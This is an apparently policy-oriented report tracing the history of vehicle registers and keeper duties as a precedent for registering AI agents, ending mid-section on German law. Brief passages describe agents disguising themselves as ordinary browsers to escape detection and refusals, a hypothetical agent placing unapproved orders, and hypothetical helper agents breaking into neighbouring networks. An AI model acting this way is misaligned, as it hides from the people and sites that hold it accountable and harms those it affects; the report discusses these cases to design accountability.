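# Vehicle Registration and Identified Keepers as a Precedent for Registering AI Agents

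## Vehicle registers, keepers and AI agents: the basic terms

Under vehicle registration, a state gives each road vehicle a number, requires the vehicle to display it, and keeps an official list linking the number to a named person or firm. In Britain the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) keeps the list, and in the United States each state keeps its own. Since 2023 researchers, and more recently legislators, have proposed similar lists for *AI agents*, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools, such as sending messages or buying goods, with little supervision. The comparison is attractive because a car's number lets a stranger find someone who must answer for the car, while a stranger who deals with an AI agent often has no way to find such a person.

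### A number plate and a log line

A driver pulling on to a roundabout in Carlisle, in the north of England, hit a cyclist and injured the cyclist's leg. The driver panicked and drove off, but a passer-by took down the number plate and gave it to the police. Officers went to the driver's home, where he admitted what he had done. He later pleaded guilty to careless driving and failing to stop, according to the Times & Star's *Carlisle man admits crashing into a cyclist and then fleeing the scene*.

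Suppose an AI agent places forty orders at a small online shop, charged to customers who never approved them. PayPal warns sellers that such orders often look valid until a customer files a dispute. When the disputes arrive, the shopkeeper opens the server log and finds one line for each order, recording a time, a network address and a short text naming the browser. These lines may be of little help. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that many agents drive an ordinary browser and so send a generic browser name, some run on a user's own machine and so arrive from a home network address, and not all identify themselves.

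Closer analysis of traffic can identify the kind of software behind it. Wang and colleagues recorded how seven agents and 56 students typed, scrolled and moved the mouse on a test website, and trained a classifier on the differences. The classifier detected all seven agents, while commercial bot detection from the internet firm Cloudflare detected one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in sorting traffic into agents, crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) and humans. These results are comparable to the description "a silver Chevrolet" in the Carlisle case, which on its own would have left police with many owners to visit.

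Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol that records what information each participant saw, for use in transaction disputes. The article's headline, however, calls the protocol "no help" when an agent buys something the customer did not approve. An honest label can also put an agent's user at a disadvantage, and someone who removes it avoids attention, unlike a driver who removes a car's plates. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refuse an agent that identifies itself as AI, and that most of these refusals disappear when the same agent claims to be a browser.

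A passer-by cannot identify a vehicle's keeper from its plate either. The plate was useful in Carlisle because an official body had recorded a name and address against it before the collision, and the police could look up the entry afterwards. Nobody had recorded an equivalent entry for the agent in the shop's log.

### What a vehicle register contains

In this report, a *register* is an official list that links an identifier to a named, reachable person or firm. According to *Release of information from DVLA's registers* (DVLA, 2022), each vehicle's entry holds the registration number, the vehicle identification number, the make and model, emissions, tax status, the name and address of the registered keeper, and the dates on which the keeper acquired and disposed of the vehicle.

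Two of those items are identifiers. The *number plate* (a license plate in the US) is the visible mark that points to the entry, and a bystander can read it. The *vehicle identification number*, or VIN, is fixed to the vehicle by its maker and stays the same when the plate or the keeper changes. *The Road Vehicles (Registration and Licensing) Regulations 2002* let a keeper ask for a plate number that previously belonged to another vehicle, for a charge of £80 and on condition that the other vehicle is available for inspection. The VIN on file still identifies the car after such a change.

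The keeper also receives a registration certificate (V5C), a paper summary of the entry that drivers call the logbook. It has tear-off slips for telling DVLA about changes such as a new keeper.

The register is public in that the state runs it, but nobody can browse it for names. DVLA releases keepers' details to the police, local authorities and others who can show "reasonable cause". The first example in the government's guidance, *Request information about a vehicle or its registered keeper from DVLA*, is finding out who was responsible for an accident. The fee for the keeper's details on a given date was £2.50 in 2022. A minister told Parliament that DVLA had disclosed keepers' details in 937,125 such cases in 2001–02, mostly to insurers and finance houses (Hansard, 2003). Hansard's *Vehicle Registration* records that the police seldom needed to ask DVLA, because they normally took the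 names of present keepers from the police national computer, which held extracts of the register.

### Owner, keeper and driver

DVLA describes the registered keeper as a "first point of contact" for establishing where liability may lie, since the keeper may not have been near the vehicle at the time. The *owner* holds legal title, the *keeper* is the person or firm recorded as responsible for the vehicle, and the *driver* is whoever was at the wheel. The 2002 regulations define a keeper as "the person by whom that vehicle is kept", and the minister stated in 2003 that the register does not show who owns the vehicle.

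With a leased company car, different parties can hold these roles. For example, a leasing company buys a hatchback and leases it for three years to an engineering firm, which gives the keys to a sales representative. *27. Motor Vehicles*, the British government's guidance for officials who handle insolvent estates, confirms that the leasing company remains the owner throughout. The leasing company is generally the registered keeper too, according to The AA's *Who is the registered keeper of a leased car*. The representative is the driver. The engineering firm pays for the car and decides who drives it, but its name may not appear in the register.

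If a camera photographs the car speeding, the notice goes to the leasing company. According to Auto Express' *Who is the registered keeper of a lease car?*, the company may pay a fine and charge the customer, or it may pass on the customer's details, which is more likely with a police notice. *Penalties incurred abroad*, from the BVRLA, a trade body for rental and leasing firms, advises members who receive foreign penalties to say who had the vehicle on hire or lease, if the contract allows. So the leasing company names the engineering firm, and the firm names the representative. Only the leasing company's name comes from the register; the firm's comes from the lease contract, and the representative's from whatever record the firm keeps of its cars.

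Motoring guides disagree about who the keeper of a leased or company car is. A second Auto Express article, *A car's registered keeper and owner isn't always the same person*, gives employees with company cars and private drivers with leased ones as examples of registered keepers. The AA's account and the magazine's own page on leasing are better guides to what leasing companies do, but the disagreement is understandable. Who the keeper is depends on whose name went on the registration form and on rules about what a keeper is responsible for, rather than on anything about the car itself. British law built up those rules in stages.

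### What an AI agent consists of

A customer might ask a booking agent to find a return flight to Lisbon for under £300 and buy it. The agent is built around a *model*, a large neural network that produces text. It also has written instructions, often called a system prompt, which set out how it should behave, and a set of *tools*, which are commands for actions such as opening a page, clicking a button or filling in a form. The agent works in a loop. The model receives the current state of the web page and returns a command, the software carries out the command, and the model receives the page's new state. The seven agents that Wang and colleagues studied all completed a mock flight booking this way, mostly within about three minutes, on a site that used date pickers and drop-down menus.

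An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, and it may last milliseconds or months. If a thousand customers ask an agent for flights at once, a thousand instances run. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an instance as tied to a particular user, with its own interaction history, memory and set of tools. The distinction between an agent and its instances matters for blame, because two instances of the same agent can serve different people and behave differently.

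Unlike a car, an instance has no physical body of its own. Chan and colleagues point out that one piece of hardware may process requests from several instances together. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. One agent can also start others. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose AI assistant starts many helper agents to speed up the internet connection, and some of them break into neighbouring networks. When investigators arrive three months later, several of the helpers no longer exist. The paper's opening question, "Which AI Did It?", seldom arises in that form with cars, because the car usually still exists.

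### Who stands around an agent

Several people and firms are involved in the Lisbon booking. The *model developer* trained the underlying model. The *provider* is the firm that builds and supplies the agent, often on another firm's model; here it is a software company that specialises in travel. The *deployer* is the person or firm that puts the agent into use, here a travel agency that offers it to customers on its website. The customer is the *principal*, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. The *host* is whoever owns or operates the computers the agent runs on. For a travel agency, this is often a cloud company that rents out machines.

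A *delegation* is a recorded grant of limited authority from a person or firm to another person or to an agent. The customer's permission to buy one return ticket for under £300 becomes a delegation once someone records it. The owner of an agent is whoever holds legal title to it. Ownership is harder to establish than it is for the hatchback, because the developer may hold the rights in the model, the provider the rights in the surrounding software, and the travel agency the rights in the instructions it wrote.

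One person can fill several of these roles. Two of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source, so anyone can download and run them. Someone who runs one on a laptop to book a holiday is deployer, principal and host at once. In a large company, different parties fill these roles. Chan and colleagues suggest that the employee using an agent, the managers who review its actions and the company itself might each bear some responsibility.

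Saying that the user is responsible for an AI agent's actions does not explain how an airline, a shop or a court can find out who the user was, which is why Hadfield (2026) calls it the "glib answer" in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. This was mostly not a problem with agents in mid-2025, because customers had to enter their own names and card details to complete a transaction, but developers are working to remove that step.

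The proposed remedy is an *agent ID*, an identifier attached to an agent or its actions that can be traced to a responsible person or firm. Writers use the term differently. For Chan and colleagues, an agent ID is a container of information about an instance, and a separate process, which they call identity binding, links the agent to a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in earlier proposals, between an identifier showing that an agent was involved and a registration that ties the agent to an identified legal person, which is what the shopkeeper with forty disputed orders needs.

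Chan and colleagues compare identity binding with the way license plates and registries associate cars with drivers. In Britain, however, the plate is linked to the car's keeper, who may then have to say who was driving. Chan and colleagues add that a link to a legal person need not be visible to everyone, and DVLA likewise does not show keepers' addresses to everyone.

### Registration, licensing, type approval and insurance

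A car on the road is subject to several schemes at once, and the phrase "registering AI agents" can suggest any of them. The last column of the table is hypothetical.

| Function | Question | For a car in Britain | For the booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who is responsible? | An entry naming the keeper | An entry naming a person or firm |
| Licensing | Who may operate? | A driving licence | Permission to run agents that spend money |
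| Type approval | Is the product safe? | Official approval of the design | Safety tests before release |
| Insurance | Who pays? | Cover for harm to other people | Cover for wrong or fraudulent bookings |

The word "licence" has several meanings here. Americans call the mark of registration a license plate, while in British law a "vehicle licence" concerns tax. DVLA records drivers in a separate register from vehicles, with their entitlements, convictions and relevant medical details. In the Carlisle case, police traced the plate to a house, and the court then put ten points on the man's driving licence, two short of a ban. Heavy goods vehicles also involve an operator's licence, which belongs to the business and which it cannot transfer to anyone else. Type approval applies to a design, which thousands of cars may share, and its number is listed separately from the plate number and the VIN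 on the registration certificate. An accurate entry in the register does not show that a car's brakes work.

The schemes depend on one another. British law makes it an offence, with some exceptions, to be the registered keeper of an uninsured vehicle, and that offence depends on having a list of keepers. Registration can also gradually become licensing. Hadfield defines registration as a formal requirement that a person or thing be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in a jurisdiction. Her earlier proposal for registering the most advanced AI models required only disclosure, with no standard or test. She goes further for agents, arguing that if those who deal with an agent must first check its registration, an authority can shut the agent out of the market by revoking that registration. An authority with that power decides who may operate. People who object to government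 safety tests for AI are therefore objecting to type approval and may accept a register, but those who worry about the power to revoke registration have reason to object to the register too.

### Holder, transfer and rented machines

How much of the vehicle registration system could carry over to AI agents depends on three questions that are fairly settled for cars.

The leased hatchback has one registered keeper, however many firms have an interest in it. For the booking agent, the developer, provider, deployer, principal or host could each hold the registration, and they differ in what they can do and what they know. The provider can alter the agent, the travel agency can say which customer it was serving, and the cloud company may know little more than which account pays for the machines.

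When a car is sold, the seller gives it up, and DVLA changes the name in the register entry once it is notified. Someone who sells an AI agent, however, can hand over a copy and keep running the original. The buyer may also replace the agent's instructions or even its model while keeping its name, and agents have no obvious equivalent of a VIN to link the altered agent to the one that was sold.

A hire car carries the same plate for every customer, and the hire firm records who took it and when. An AI agent on rented computers may share a machine with strangers' software and move to another machine halfway through a task. The network address in the shopkeeper's log may then belong to the cloud company, which neither wrote the agent nor asked for the orders. That company may be the only party the shopkeeper can find.

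## 1893 to 1974: how a number plate came to lead to a named person

At Easter 1903, the police in Hampshire, in southern England, were in much the same position as the shopkeeper with forty disputed orders. Over the holiday the chief constable received thirty or forty complaints that motor cars had done serious damage. His officers identified the drivers in only three or four cases, because the drivers had not stopped. The Marquess of Granby gave these figures to the House of Lords that May (Hansard, 1903). By the middle of August Parliament had passed the *Motor Car Act 1903*, which gave Britain number plates, local registers and a duty on owners to help find a driver. Bringing the local registers together took another seventy years.

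### Drivers nobody could name

Members of both Houses had similar stories. According to Hansard, Sir Frederick Banbury told the Commons in June about a car carrying five men that frightened a horse so badly it nearly went over a hedge. The men drove on without helping the servant in charge of the horse. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, the Secretary for Scotland, had received many complaints about people who hired cars for a short time and drove them through districts where nobody knew them. The hire firm presumably had its customer's name, but a villager who saw the car pass could not tell which firm to ask.

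Police sometimes identified motorists without using plates. When an MP asked about a cyclist who had arrived at hospital unconscious after a collision, the minister replied that police had arrested the motorist within a few hours, according to Hansard. The family-history company Findmypast notes that some local forces kept informal records of the cars in their area. These records were of little use once cars began to travel far from home.

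Not every story in these debates was true. The Earl of Camperdown had quoted a newspaper report that a motorist near Sutton left a woman where she fell. Hansard records that he later had to tell the Lords that no car was present and that a haymaking machine had frightened her horse. The Hampshire figures are better evidence because they came from a chief constable's report, although they cover only one county over one holiday.

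### From a name on the vehicle to a number

Ten years earlier, a Paris police ordinance of 14 August 1893 had required each motor vehicle to carry a metal plate on its left side showing the owner's name and address and the number from the application for authorisation. Transportation History's *1893* (2019) describes this as the first motor vehicle registration in any country and traces the idea back to carriages. In 1749 a Paris police officer proposed a register of vehicles to Louis XV to keep track of criminals. The king did not act on it, but in 1783 Louis XVI ordered the city's coachmen to display their names and addresses on metal plates. Hackney coaches were using duplicate numbers to escape punishment as early as 1737, according to an order from that year cited in Pour mémoire (2008), the history journal of the French environment ministry.

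A plate with a name and address on it works without a register, but a bystander has to be close enough to read several words on the side of a moving vehicle, and anyone else can read them too. In March 1899, France issued its first national decree on cars, which a commission had based on the Paris rules. The decree required drivers to pass an examination and the state mining service to approve vehicles, and it limited speed to 20 km/h in towns and 30 km/h in open country. According to *Il y a cent ans, la naissance du Code de la route* (Orselli, 2009), France then had about 2,500 cars and 8,000 motorised cycles, compared with 1.6 million private horse-drawn carriages.

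In August 1901 a French motorist killed someone and fled. According to *Une petite histoire des plaques d'immatriculation en France*, by Francoplaque, an association that studies number plates, the case showed that people could identify a passing car only if it carried a large, legible number. The government introduced number plates on 11 September. Each number had up to three digits and a letter for one of about fifteen mining districts, because the mining service already approved the vehicles. The rule applied only to cars capable of more than 30 km/h. Such a number is easier to read from the roadside than an address, but linking it to a person requires a register.

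### What motorists objected to

The British magazine Autocar was already campaigning against number plates in 1900, when it compared them to the "mark of Cain". Its *Controversy over introduction of numberplates* reprints many of the arguments. In 1901 the Automobile Club sent county councils a manifesto, signed by 99% of its members, which warned that numbers would disfigure private vehicles and imply that their owners were likely to misbehave. The club expected the stigma to stop gentlemen from buying cars. One Autocar reader objected to his private carriage standing in the station yard with a placard suited to a cab, and another predicted the end of the industry.

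Chief constables answered the complaint that number plates were insulting. Captain Drummond pointed out that constables wore numbers, and Lieutenant Colonel Daniell said that steam launches carried them too. Mr Paynton Piggott argued that a number would help considerate drivers by showing that they had nothing to hide. Many of Autocar's readers remained opposed.

The club changed its position because of the 12-mile-an-hour speed limit, which motorists widely ignored. It concluded in 1902 that drivers had to accept either identification or the existing limit. That year it promoted its own bill for conspicuous numbers and driving licences, according to Hansard (1902). Lord Balfour of Burleigh described the same exchange from the government's side in 1903, saying that if police could identify the minority who drove badly, the law could let everyone drive faster. The act that followed raised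 the general limit to 20 miles an hour.

The prediction about sales was wrong, but the worry about false accusations was better founded. One correspondent feared that practical jokers and nervous people would report his number without good reason. In France, the police caused a similar problem by noting the numbers of passing cars and issuing penalties afterwards, often after misreading the plate. Drivers complained that they learned of the charge too late to find witnesses. Pour mémoire puts the rate in Paris at 1.6 penalties per car per year between 1905 and 1909, about five times the rate when the journal appeared. Drivers founded a league in December 1904 and fought the practice until the late 1920s, when police largely gave it up. The practice returned later with automatic speed cameras.

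Other critics thought numbers would achieve too little. Mr Nussey, the MP for Pontefract, saw no use in recognising a car's number after the car had nearly killed someone, and wanted to ban cars that could exceed about 15 or 20 miles an hour. He was right that a register mainly helps after harm is done. Its deterrent effect depends on drivers believing that someone will read the number and act on it.

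### The Motor Car Act 1903

From 1 January 1904, owners had to register each car with the council of a county or county borough, for a fee of 20 shillings, or five shillings for a motor cycle. The council gave every car a separate number, and the car had to carry a mark showing both the number and the council. Anyone who drove an unregistered car on a public highway, or one with a missing or obscured mark, committed an offence. Drivers also needed a licence, which cost five shillings a year. The council had to grant one to any resident aged 17 or over who applied and was not disqualified.

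Together these rules let police trace a car to a person. A witness noted the mark, the mark identified the council, and the council's register identified the owner. If a driver who had driven recklessly, negligently or dangerously refused to give a name, or gave a false one, the owner had to supply any information "within his power to give" that might lead to the driver. An owner who withheld it committed an offence too. The duty was narrow until later law widened it. It did not apply to every offence, and an owner who did not know who had taken the car had nothing to supply.

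The act also required drivers to stop after an accident and, if asked, to give their own name and address, the owner's, and the car's number. The maximum fine for failing to do so was £10, or £20 for a second offence. Camperdown had argued for prison, and the Earl of Portsmouth gave the example of a driver who runs over a child and speeds away, and who would be fined only £10 even if caught. The government replied that a driver who had caused the accident by bad driving would face the heavier penalties for that. This answer was reasonable only if police could find the driver, and they relied on the number plate to do so.

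The county councils also asked for an offence of forging, altering or lending a mark, and Parliament added one. Balfour of Burleigh did not expect people to commit it often. Hansard's list of debates includes an MP's question in May 1905 about motor-bicycle numbers altered to avoid identification.

As an exception to the rule of one number per car, a manufacturer or dealer could pay up to £3 a year for a general mark to use on any car on trial. The mark identified a business, which then had to know which car it had sent out and with whom. France introduced a similar series for dealers in 1909 and, after various frauds, tightened the conditions in 1912 and 1913.

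### Initials and home-made plates in the United States

On 25 April 1901, New York became the first American state to require car owners to register. They also had to put their initials on the back of the car, in letters at least three inches high. *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates* (Fabry, 2016) reports that seventeen people had applied by 2 May and 715 by September, and that there were 1,566 licences by the following April. As in Britain, motorists accepted identification in return for freer use of the roads. According to a newspaper of the time, they welcomed the law because it stopped local authorities from banning cars or setting very low speed limits.

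The state did not supply plates. Some owners fixed metal house letters to leather or wood, and others painted their initials on the car. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, has a leather plate from 1901, and its page *New York License Plate, 1901* says that owners could also buy a kit. Too many owners shared the same initials, so in May 1903 the legislature told the secretary of state to assign each owner a number instead. Massachusetts began to issue official plates that year, while New Yorkers kept providing their own until 1910. By then New York had assigned more than 105,000 numbers, according to *American Pre-State License Plate History*, a collector's account.

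Plates that owners could make at home were also easy to fake. The collector's account describes motorists who skipped registration and paid someone to make up a number. Chicago responded in 1903 by issuing the digits itself, six inches tall and in a style that hardware shops did not sell. Fakes remained so common that the city began to issue complete plates in 1904. Chicago's experience showed that the authority had to control the plates as well as the register, or at least make fakes easy to spot.

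In Pennsylvania each county started its numbers at 1, so cars from different counties could carry the same number with nothing to tell them apart. New York's statute, as quoted in *People v. MacWilliams*, provided for a book listing certificate holders in alphabetical order. Such a book is poorly suited to finding a name when a witness to an accident has only the car's number.

### What the first registers could not do

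The French records show most clearly how an early register worked in practice. In 1902 a senator named Denoix complained that the rear number was too low to read through the dust thrown up by a fast car, and that the system was useless in the countryside. Abel Ballif reported in 1904 that some drivers disguised their plates and others displayed somebody else's number, so that the other person got the blame. Many plates hung from simple straps, so a driver could swap them for a journey. In March 1908 the government finally required owners to paint the number permanently on the vehicle or rivet the plate to it, and to light the rear number so that it could be read from as far away at night as by day. A law against fleeing an accident followed in July, nearly seven years after a deputy had proposed it.

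Even a correctly noted number did not lead quickly to a name. The mining offices assigned the numbers, but the prefectures, the state's local administrations, issued the registration papers and dealt with the public. A mining district could include a dozen prefectures, and a change to a vehicle's entry had to go back to the mining office. Until December 1920, prosecutors who had only a number had to go through the Ministry of Public Works in Paris to ask the mining office about it. The government then allowed prosecutors and police stations to write to the mining offices themselves. The judicial authorities did not officially receive the list showing which letter stood for which district until then.

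These delays arose because one office held the numbers and another held the papers, and the people who needed a name had no direct access to either. There were few enough cars that a clerk could have searched a district's list by hand in an afternoon. In 1908 the Toulouse district had 1,186 cars for nearly 2.3 million inhabitants, Rouen had 5,720 and Paris 8,106.

British registers were scattered too, although the mark showed which council to ask. An officer in Hampshire who wanted to find the owner of a car registered in Yorkshire had to contact a council there. If a car changed hands and nobody told the council, the number still led to the previous owner.

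### Log books, titles and a single computer

The Roads Act 1920 linked British vehicle registration to the vehicle tax. Section 6, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, required a council to register a vehicle when first issuing a tax licence for it, with no separate application. An owner could therefore stay off the register only by evading the tax.

From 1921, councils also issued a registration book for each vehicle, which drivers called the log book. It described the vehicle and listed the people who had kept it, but did not prove ownership. The seller passed the book to the buyer, who sent it to the council, and the council wrote in the new name. A buyer could see who had kept the car before, and had a practical reason to report the purchase.

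To combat theft, American states began to issue certificates of title from around 1920. A thief could change a number plate in minutes, and the person who registered a car might not be entitled to it. The certificate named the legal owner and identified the car by its engine or serial number. A buyer needed the seller's certificate to obtain a new one, so a stolen car without its papers became harder to sell. Britain never adopted such a document for cars, which is one reason its register names keepers while American states record owners.

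France reorganised its registers twice. In 1928 the prefectures took over all registration work from the mining offices, using number formats with plenty of room for growth. The Second World War then made the records unreliable. The French and German authorities requisitioned vehicles, fighting destroyed others, and after 1944 civilians bought surplus American ones, which they did not always register. Officials considered checking every existing registration paper, but instead they started a new system on 1 April 1950 and set a deadline of July 1955 for renumbering every vehicle. More than three quarters of the old system's numbers were still unused, so the purpose was to find out which vehicles still existed and who had them.

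Britain's councils kept separate registers until 1974, when a central office in Swansea, the forerunner of the DVLA, took over registration. Staff transferred the local files to one computer over the following years. By then the country had about 17 million licensed vehicles. A police officer with a registration number no longer had to work out which council to ask, and a keeper who moved to another county stayed in the same register.

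### Bicycles

Cyclists could also injure people and disappear, and there were far more of them than motorists. In 1913 cyclists made up 27% of French road traffic, measured by distance travelled, while motor vehicles made up 8%, according to Orselli. Most countries nevertheless left bicycles unregistered, and several places that tried registration abandoned it.

The largest of these attempts took place in wartime France. With petrol scarce, a bicycle came to cost a month's pay, and thefts rose sharply. From November 1940 one department after another required bicycles to carry yellow number plates, and clerks registered several million within three or four months. Paris alone registered about 1.5 million between 1941 and 1944, slightly more than the number of cars it registered between 1928 and 1950. Pour mémoire suggests that the aim may have been to control theft, but the plates also helped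 the occupiers. In many cases police arrested members of the Resistance, or Jews, after checking a bicycle plate. The French authorities abolished the scheme soon after the Liberation. The arrests are a far graver example of what a government can do with a register built for another purpose than the nuisance reports and unfair fines that had worried Edwardian motorists.

Peacetime schemes ended for more ordinary reasons. Toronto licensed bicycles from 1935 to 1957 and stopped partly because the scheme led young children to break the law and damaged their relations with the police. Cyclists in Switzerland had to display a plate, and later a sticker, to prove they had liability insurance. The Swiss abolished the requirement from 2012 because most people already had private insurance that would pay for the damage, and the stickers no longer justified their administrative cost.

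## 1909 to 2012: who counts as the keeper and what the keeper must answer for

In June 2001 a speed camera photographed an Alvis travelling at 47 miles an hour where the limit was 30. A week later Surrey Police wrote to the car's registered keeper, Idris Francis, to ask who had been driving. Francis replied that he had a right to remain silent. The register gave the police a name and address, but it did not show who was driving that day. They could press Francis for an answer only because a separate law made it an offence for a keeper to withhold the driver's name.

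How useful a register entry is depends on the duties the law attaches to it. Some laws require the keeper to name someone else, and others make the keeper pay. Countries also differ on whose name belongs in the entry.

### Whose name is on the register

Under Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988*, the registered keeper is the person in whose name the vehicle is registered, but the duty to identify a driver falls on "the person keeping the vehicle". These are usually the same person, but a mother may register a car that her son keeps at his university. Parliament addressed such cases in the parking rules it passed in 2012, *Recovery of unpaid parking charges*. Under those rules, the keeper is whoever kept the vehicle at the time of parking, and a court presumes that this was the registered keeper unless someone, such as the registered keeper, proves otherwise.

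The meaning of "owner" varies too. Under the 1988 act, an owner must help the police find out whether a driver had insurance. For this duty, the "owner" of a hired vehicle includes each party to the hiring agreement, so the police can ask the hire firm, the customer or both.

German law places its duties on the *Halter*, a word usually translated as keeper. The statute does not define the term, but the courts have held that the Halter is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has the control over it that such use requires. Using a vehicle on one's own account broadly means taking the benefit and paying the running costs. Legal title alone does not determine who the Halter is. In 1983 the Federal Court of Justice held that the customer, rather than the leasing company, is normally the Halter of a car on a long lease. A firm that rents out cars by the day usually remains the Halter.

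The two approaches give different answers for the leased hatchback that an engineering firm provides to its sales representative. In Britain the register generally leads to the leasing company, which may never have seen the car. Under the German test the Halter would probably be the engineering firm, which pays for the car and decides who drives it. The German answer is closer to the driver and to the party that can prevent bad driving, but it is harder to check than the British one. A stranger cannot see who pays for the fuel, and the name in the register may be wrong even though nobody has lied.

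American states tie registration to ownership. An applicant normally has to produce a certificate of title or apply for one at the same time. A bank that finances a car appears on the title as a lienholder, with a claim on the car, but the borrower counts as the owner. A leasing company holds the title to a leased car, but the registration may name the customer. New York's definition of "owner" also includes anyone who has exclusive use of a vehicle for more than thirty days, so a leased car there can have two legal owners.

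### Four fields for three people

The European Union did not choose between these approaches. Its *Council Directive 1999/37/EC* (1999) gives every item on a registration certificate a standard code, so that a police officer in Portugal can read a Finnish certificate. The codes beginning with C cover people. The last column of the table shows what an official could enter under each code for the leased hatchback.

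| Code | Content | Required? | Leased hatchback |
|---|---|---|---|
| C.1 | Holder: the person in whose name the vehicle is registered | Yes | Leasing company |
| C.2 | Owner, repeated if there are several | No | Leasing company |
| C.3 | Someone with a legal right to use the vehicle other than ownership | No | Engineering firm |
| C.4 | Whether the holder is the owner | Yes, if C.2 is missing | Holder is the owner |

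Code C.4 on the registration certificate can state that the holder is the owner, that the holder is not the owner, or that the certificate does not identify the holder as the owner. German certificates use the third option, which leaves ownership open. According to the European Commission, Luxembourg's certificate has separate fields for the holder, the owner and the lawful user. None of the codes covers the driver, who can change several times a day.

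A country can therefore comply with the directive by naming one person and stating that this person may not be the owner. Countries with such different registers could not readily have agreed on more. This is enough for a traffic officer, who needs a first person to contact, but less helpful to someone who wants to know who can sell the car or who profits from it.

The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive on 24 April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness Package* (2025). Drafts the Council considered that November included an option to leave the owner's details out of the data every register must hold. National ministers agreed on a compromise on 4 December. Their text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would have registers include the owner's details "where available". It would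 also make a digital certificate the default after five years.

Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Roadworthiness package*, 2026). The new rules cover digital registration certificates (VerkehrsRundschau, *Digitaler Fahrzeugschein*). Both institutions must still formally adopt the deal, and member states would then have three years to write it into national law (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections*, 2026). The 1999 directive and its four fields remain in force until the replacement takes effect.

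### Naming the driver

Section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, the rule applied to Francis, takes effect when the police allege that a driver has committed one of a long list of offences, from speeding to manslaughter. The keeper must then give whatever information the police require about the driver's identity. Anyone else the police ask must give any information "in his power to give" that may help identify the driver.

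The 1903 act applied almost the same phrase to owners. The modern law is stricter with keepers. A keeper who cannot name the driver commits an offence unless he shows that he did not know who it was and could not have found out "with reasonable diligence". Someone who lends a car to four friends for a weekend without asking who drove at what times cannot rely on ignorance alone.

If an officer does not stop the driver, the police must send the registered keeper a notice within 14 days, according to the law firm Hodgkinsons' *Failure to Provide Driver Information*. The keeper then has 28 days to reply. When Francis received his notice, a keeper who failed to reply faced a fine of up to £1,000 and three penalty points. The points have since risen to six. The increase matters because keepers have an incentive to stay silent if they expect a heavier penalty for the original offence than for failing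 to reply.

Companies have a harder time than individuals claiming not to know who was driving, because a company must also show that it kept no record of its drivers and that it was reasonable not to keep one. A family business with one van might be able to show this, but an engineering firm with fifty cars and a changing sales team probably could not. Directors and managers can commit the offence too, if the company's failure happened with their consent or through their neglect. The section therefore makes it risky for a company not to keep a record of drivers, although it does not require one.

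### The right to silence

Francis refused to answer and was convicted of withholding the information. The court fined him £750 and ordered him to pay £250 in costs, and he received three penalty points. Another motorist, Gerard O'Halloran, had replied to a similar notice by admitting that he was driving when a camera recorded his car at 69 miles an hour on a motorway with a temporary limit of 40. Before his trial he asked the magistrates to exclude the admission because the law had forced him to make it. They refused, and he received a £100 fine, £150 in costs and six points.

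Both men took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which ruled on them in *Case of O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007). The men relied on the right to a fair trial, which includes protection against being forced to incriminate oneself. They argued that this protection is absolute, so the state may not threaten a suspect with punishment to obtain an admission. Earlier cases gave them some support, because the court had found a violation every time a state had directly compelled a suspect to provide information that might help to convict him.

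The British government replied that speed limits deter nobody unless police can enforce them, and that a camera cannot identify the driver. It cited research showing that cameras and similar measures had cut crashes by up to 28%. It also argued that the alternatives would be harsher on motorists, such as a law presuming that the registered keeper was the driver unless he proved otherwise.

The court sided with the government by fifteen votes to two. It accepted that the compulsion was direct, but held that direct compulsion does not always make a trial unfair. It then looked at the kind of compulsion, the safeguards and how the answer was used.

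On the first point, the judges adopted the reasoning of Lord Bingham, a senior British judge, in an earlier case about a woman suspected of drink-driving. He reasoned that people who keep or drive cars know they are entering an activity that is regulated because cars can cause grave injury. Keepers can therefore be taken to have accepted certain responsibilities, including the duty to identify a driver. The question was also narrow, because section 172 let police ask only who was driving. In earlier cases, investigators had demanded "papers and documents of any kind" or a full account of a person's movements.

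As a safeguard, a keeper who could not reasonably have known who was driving committed no offence. The keeper's answer went only to the driver's identity, and the prosecution still had to prove the rest of the speeding offence. Judge Borrego Borrego agreed with the result but thought the judgment far too elaborate, and asked why the court had spent twelve pages explaining what every motorist already knew.

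Judge Pavlovschi dissented. He pointed out that O'Halloran's forced admission was the prosecution's only evidence that he was the driver, and that he would not have been convicted without it. This is a good answer to the majority's remark that identity was only one element of the offence, since the camera had already established the others. He also found it illogical to give a speeding motorist less protection than a suspected murderer. He was less persuasive in suggesting that speed limits may need changing because so many people break them, since speeding does not become safe by being common.

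Judge Myjer's dissent concentrated on the alternatives used in other European countries, which draw conclusions from a keeper's silence or presume that the registered owner was driving unless he shows otherwise. Neither method makes silence itself a crime. Myjer also rejected the idea that motorists had consented to give up their right to silence, because such consent must be clear and unambiguous, and buying a car hardly meets that standard. He accepted that a driver might have to hand over a driving licence, because a licence, unlike a confession, exists whatever the driver wants.

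Myjer is right that implied consent is thin, since many people cannot get to work without a car. But his preferred alternative, a presumption, is not obviously gentler. The British rule penalises keepers for staying silent, while a presumption penalises silent keepers for an offence that somebody else may have committed.

The majority upheld the section 172 duty because driving was dangerous and regulated, the police could ask only one simple question, and a keeper who could not answer had a defence. A duty on the keeper of an AI agent to say who gave the agent a task would be similar. A duty to hand over all of the agent's instructions and records would be closer to the broad demands that the court had condemned in earlier cases.

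### Keeping a driver's log

Germany gives keepers more freedom to stay silent. Only the driver can be fined for speeding, and a keeper who may have been driving does not have to say so. Keepers can also refuse to give evidence against a spouse or other close relative. Their silence therefore often prevents a fine, at least when the photograph does not show a recognisable face.

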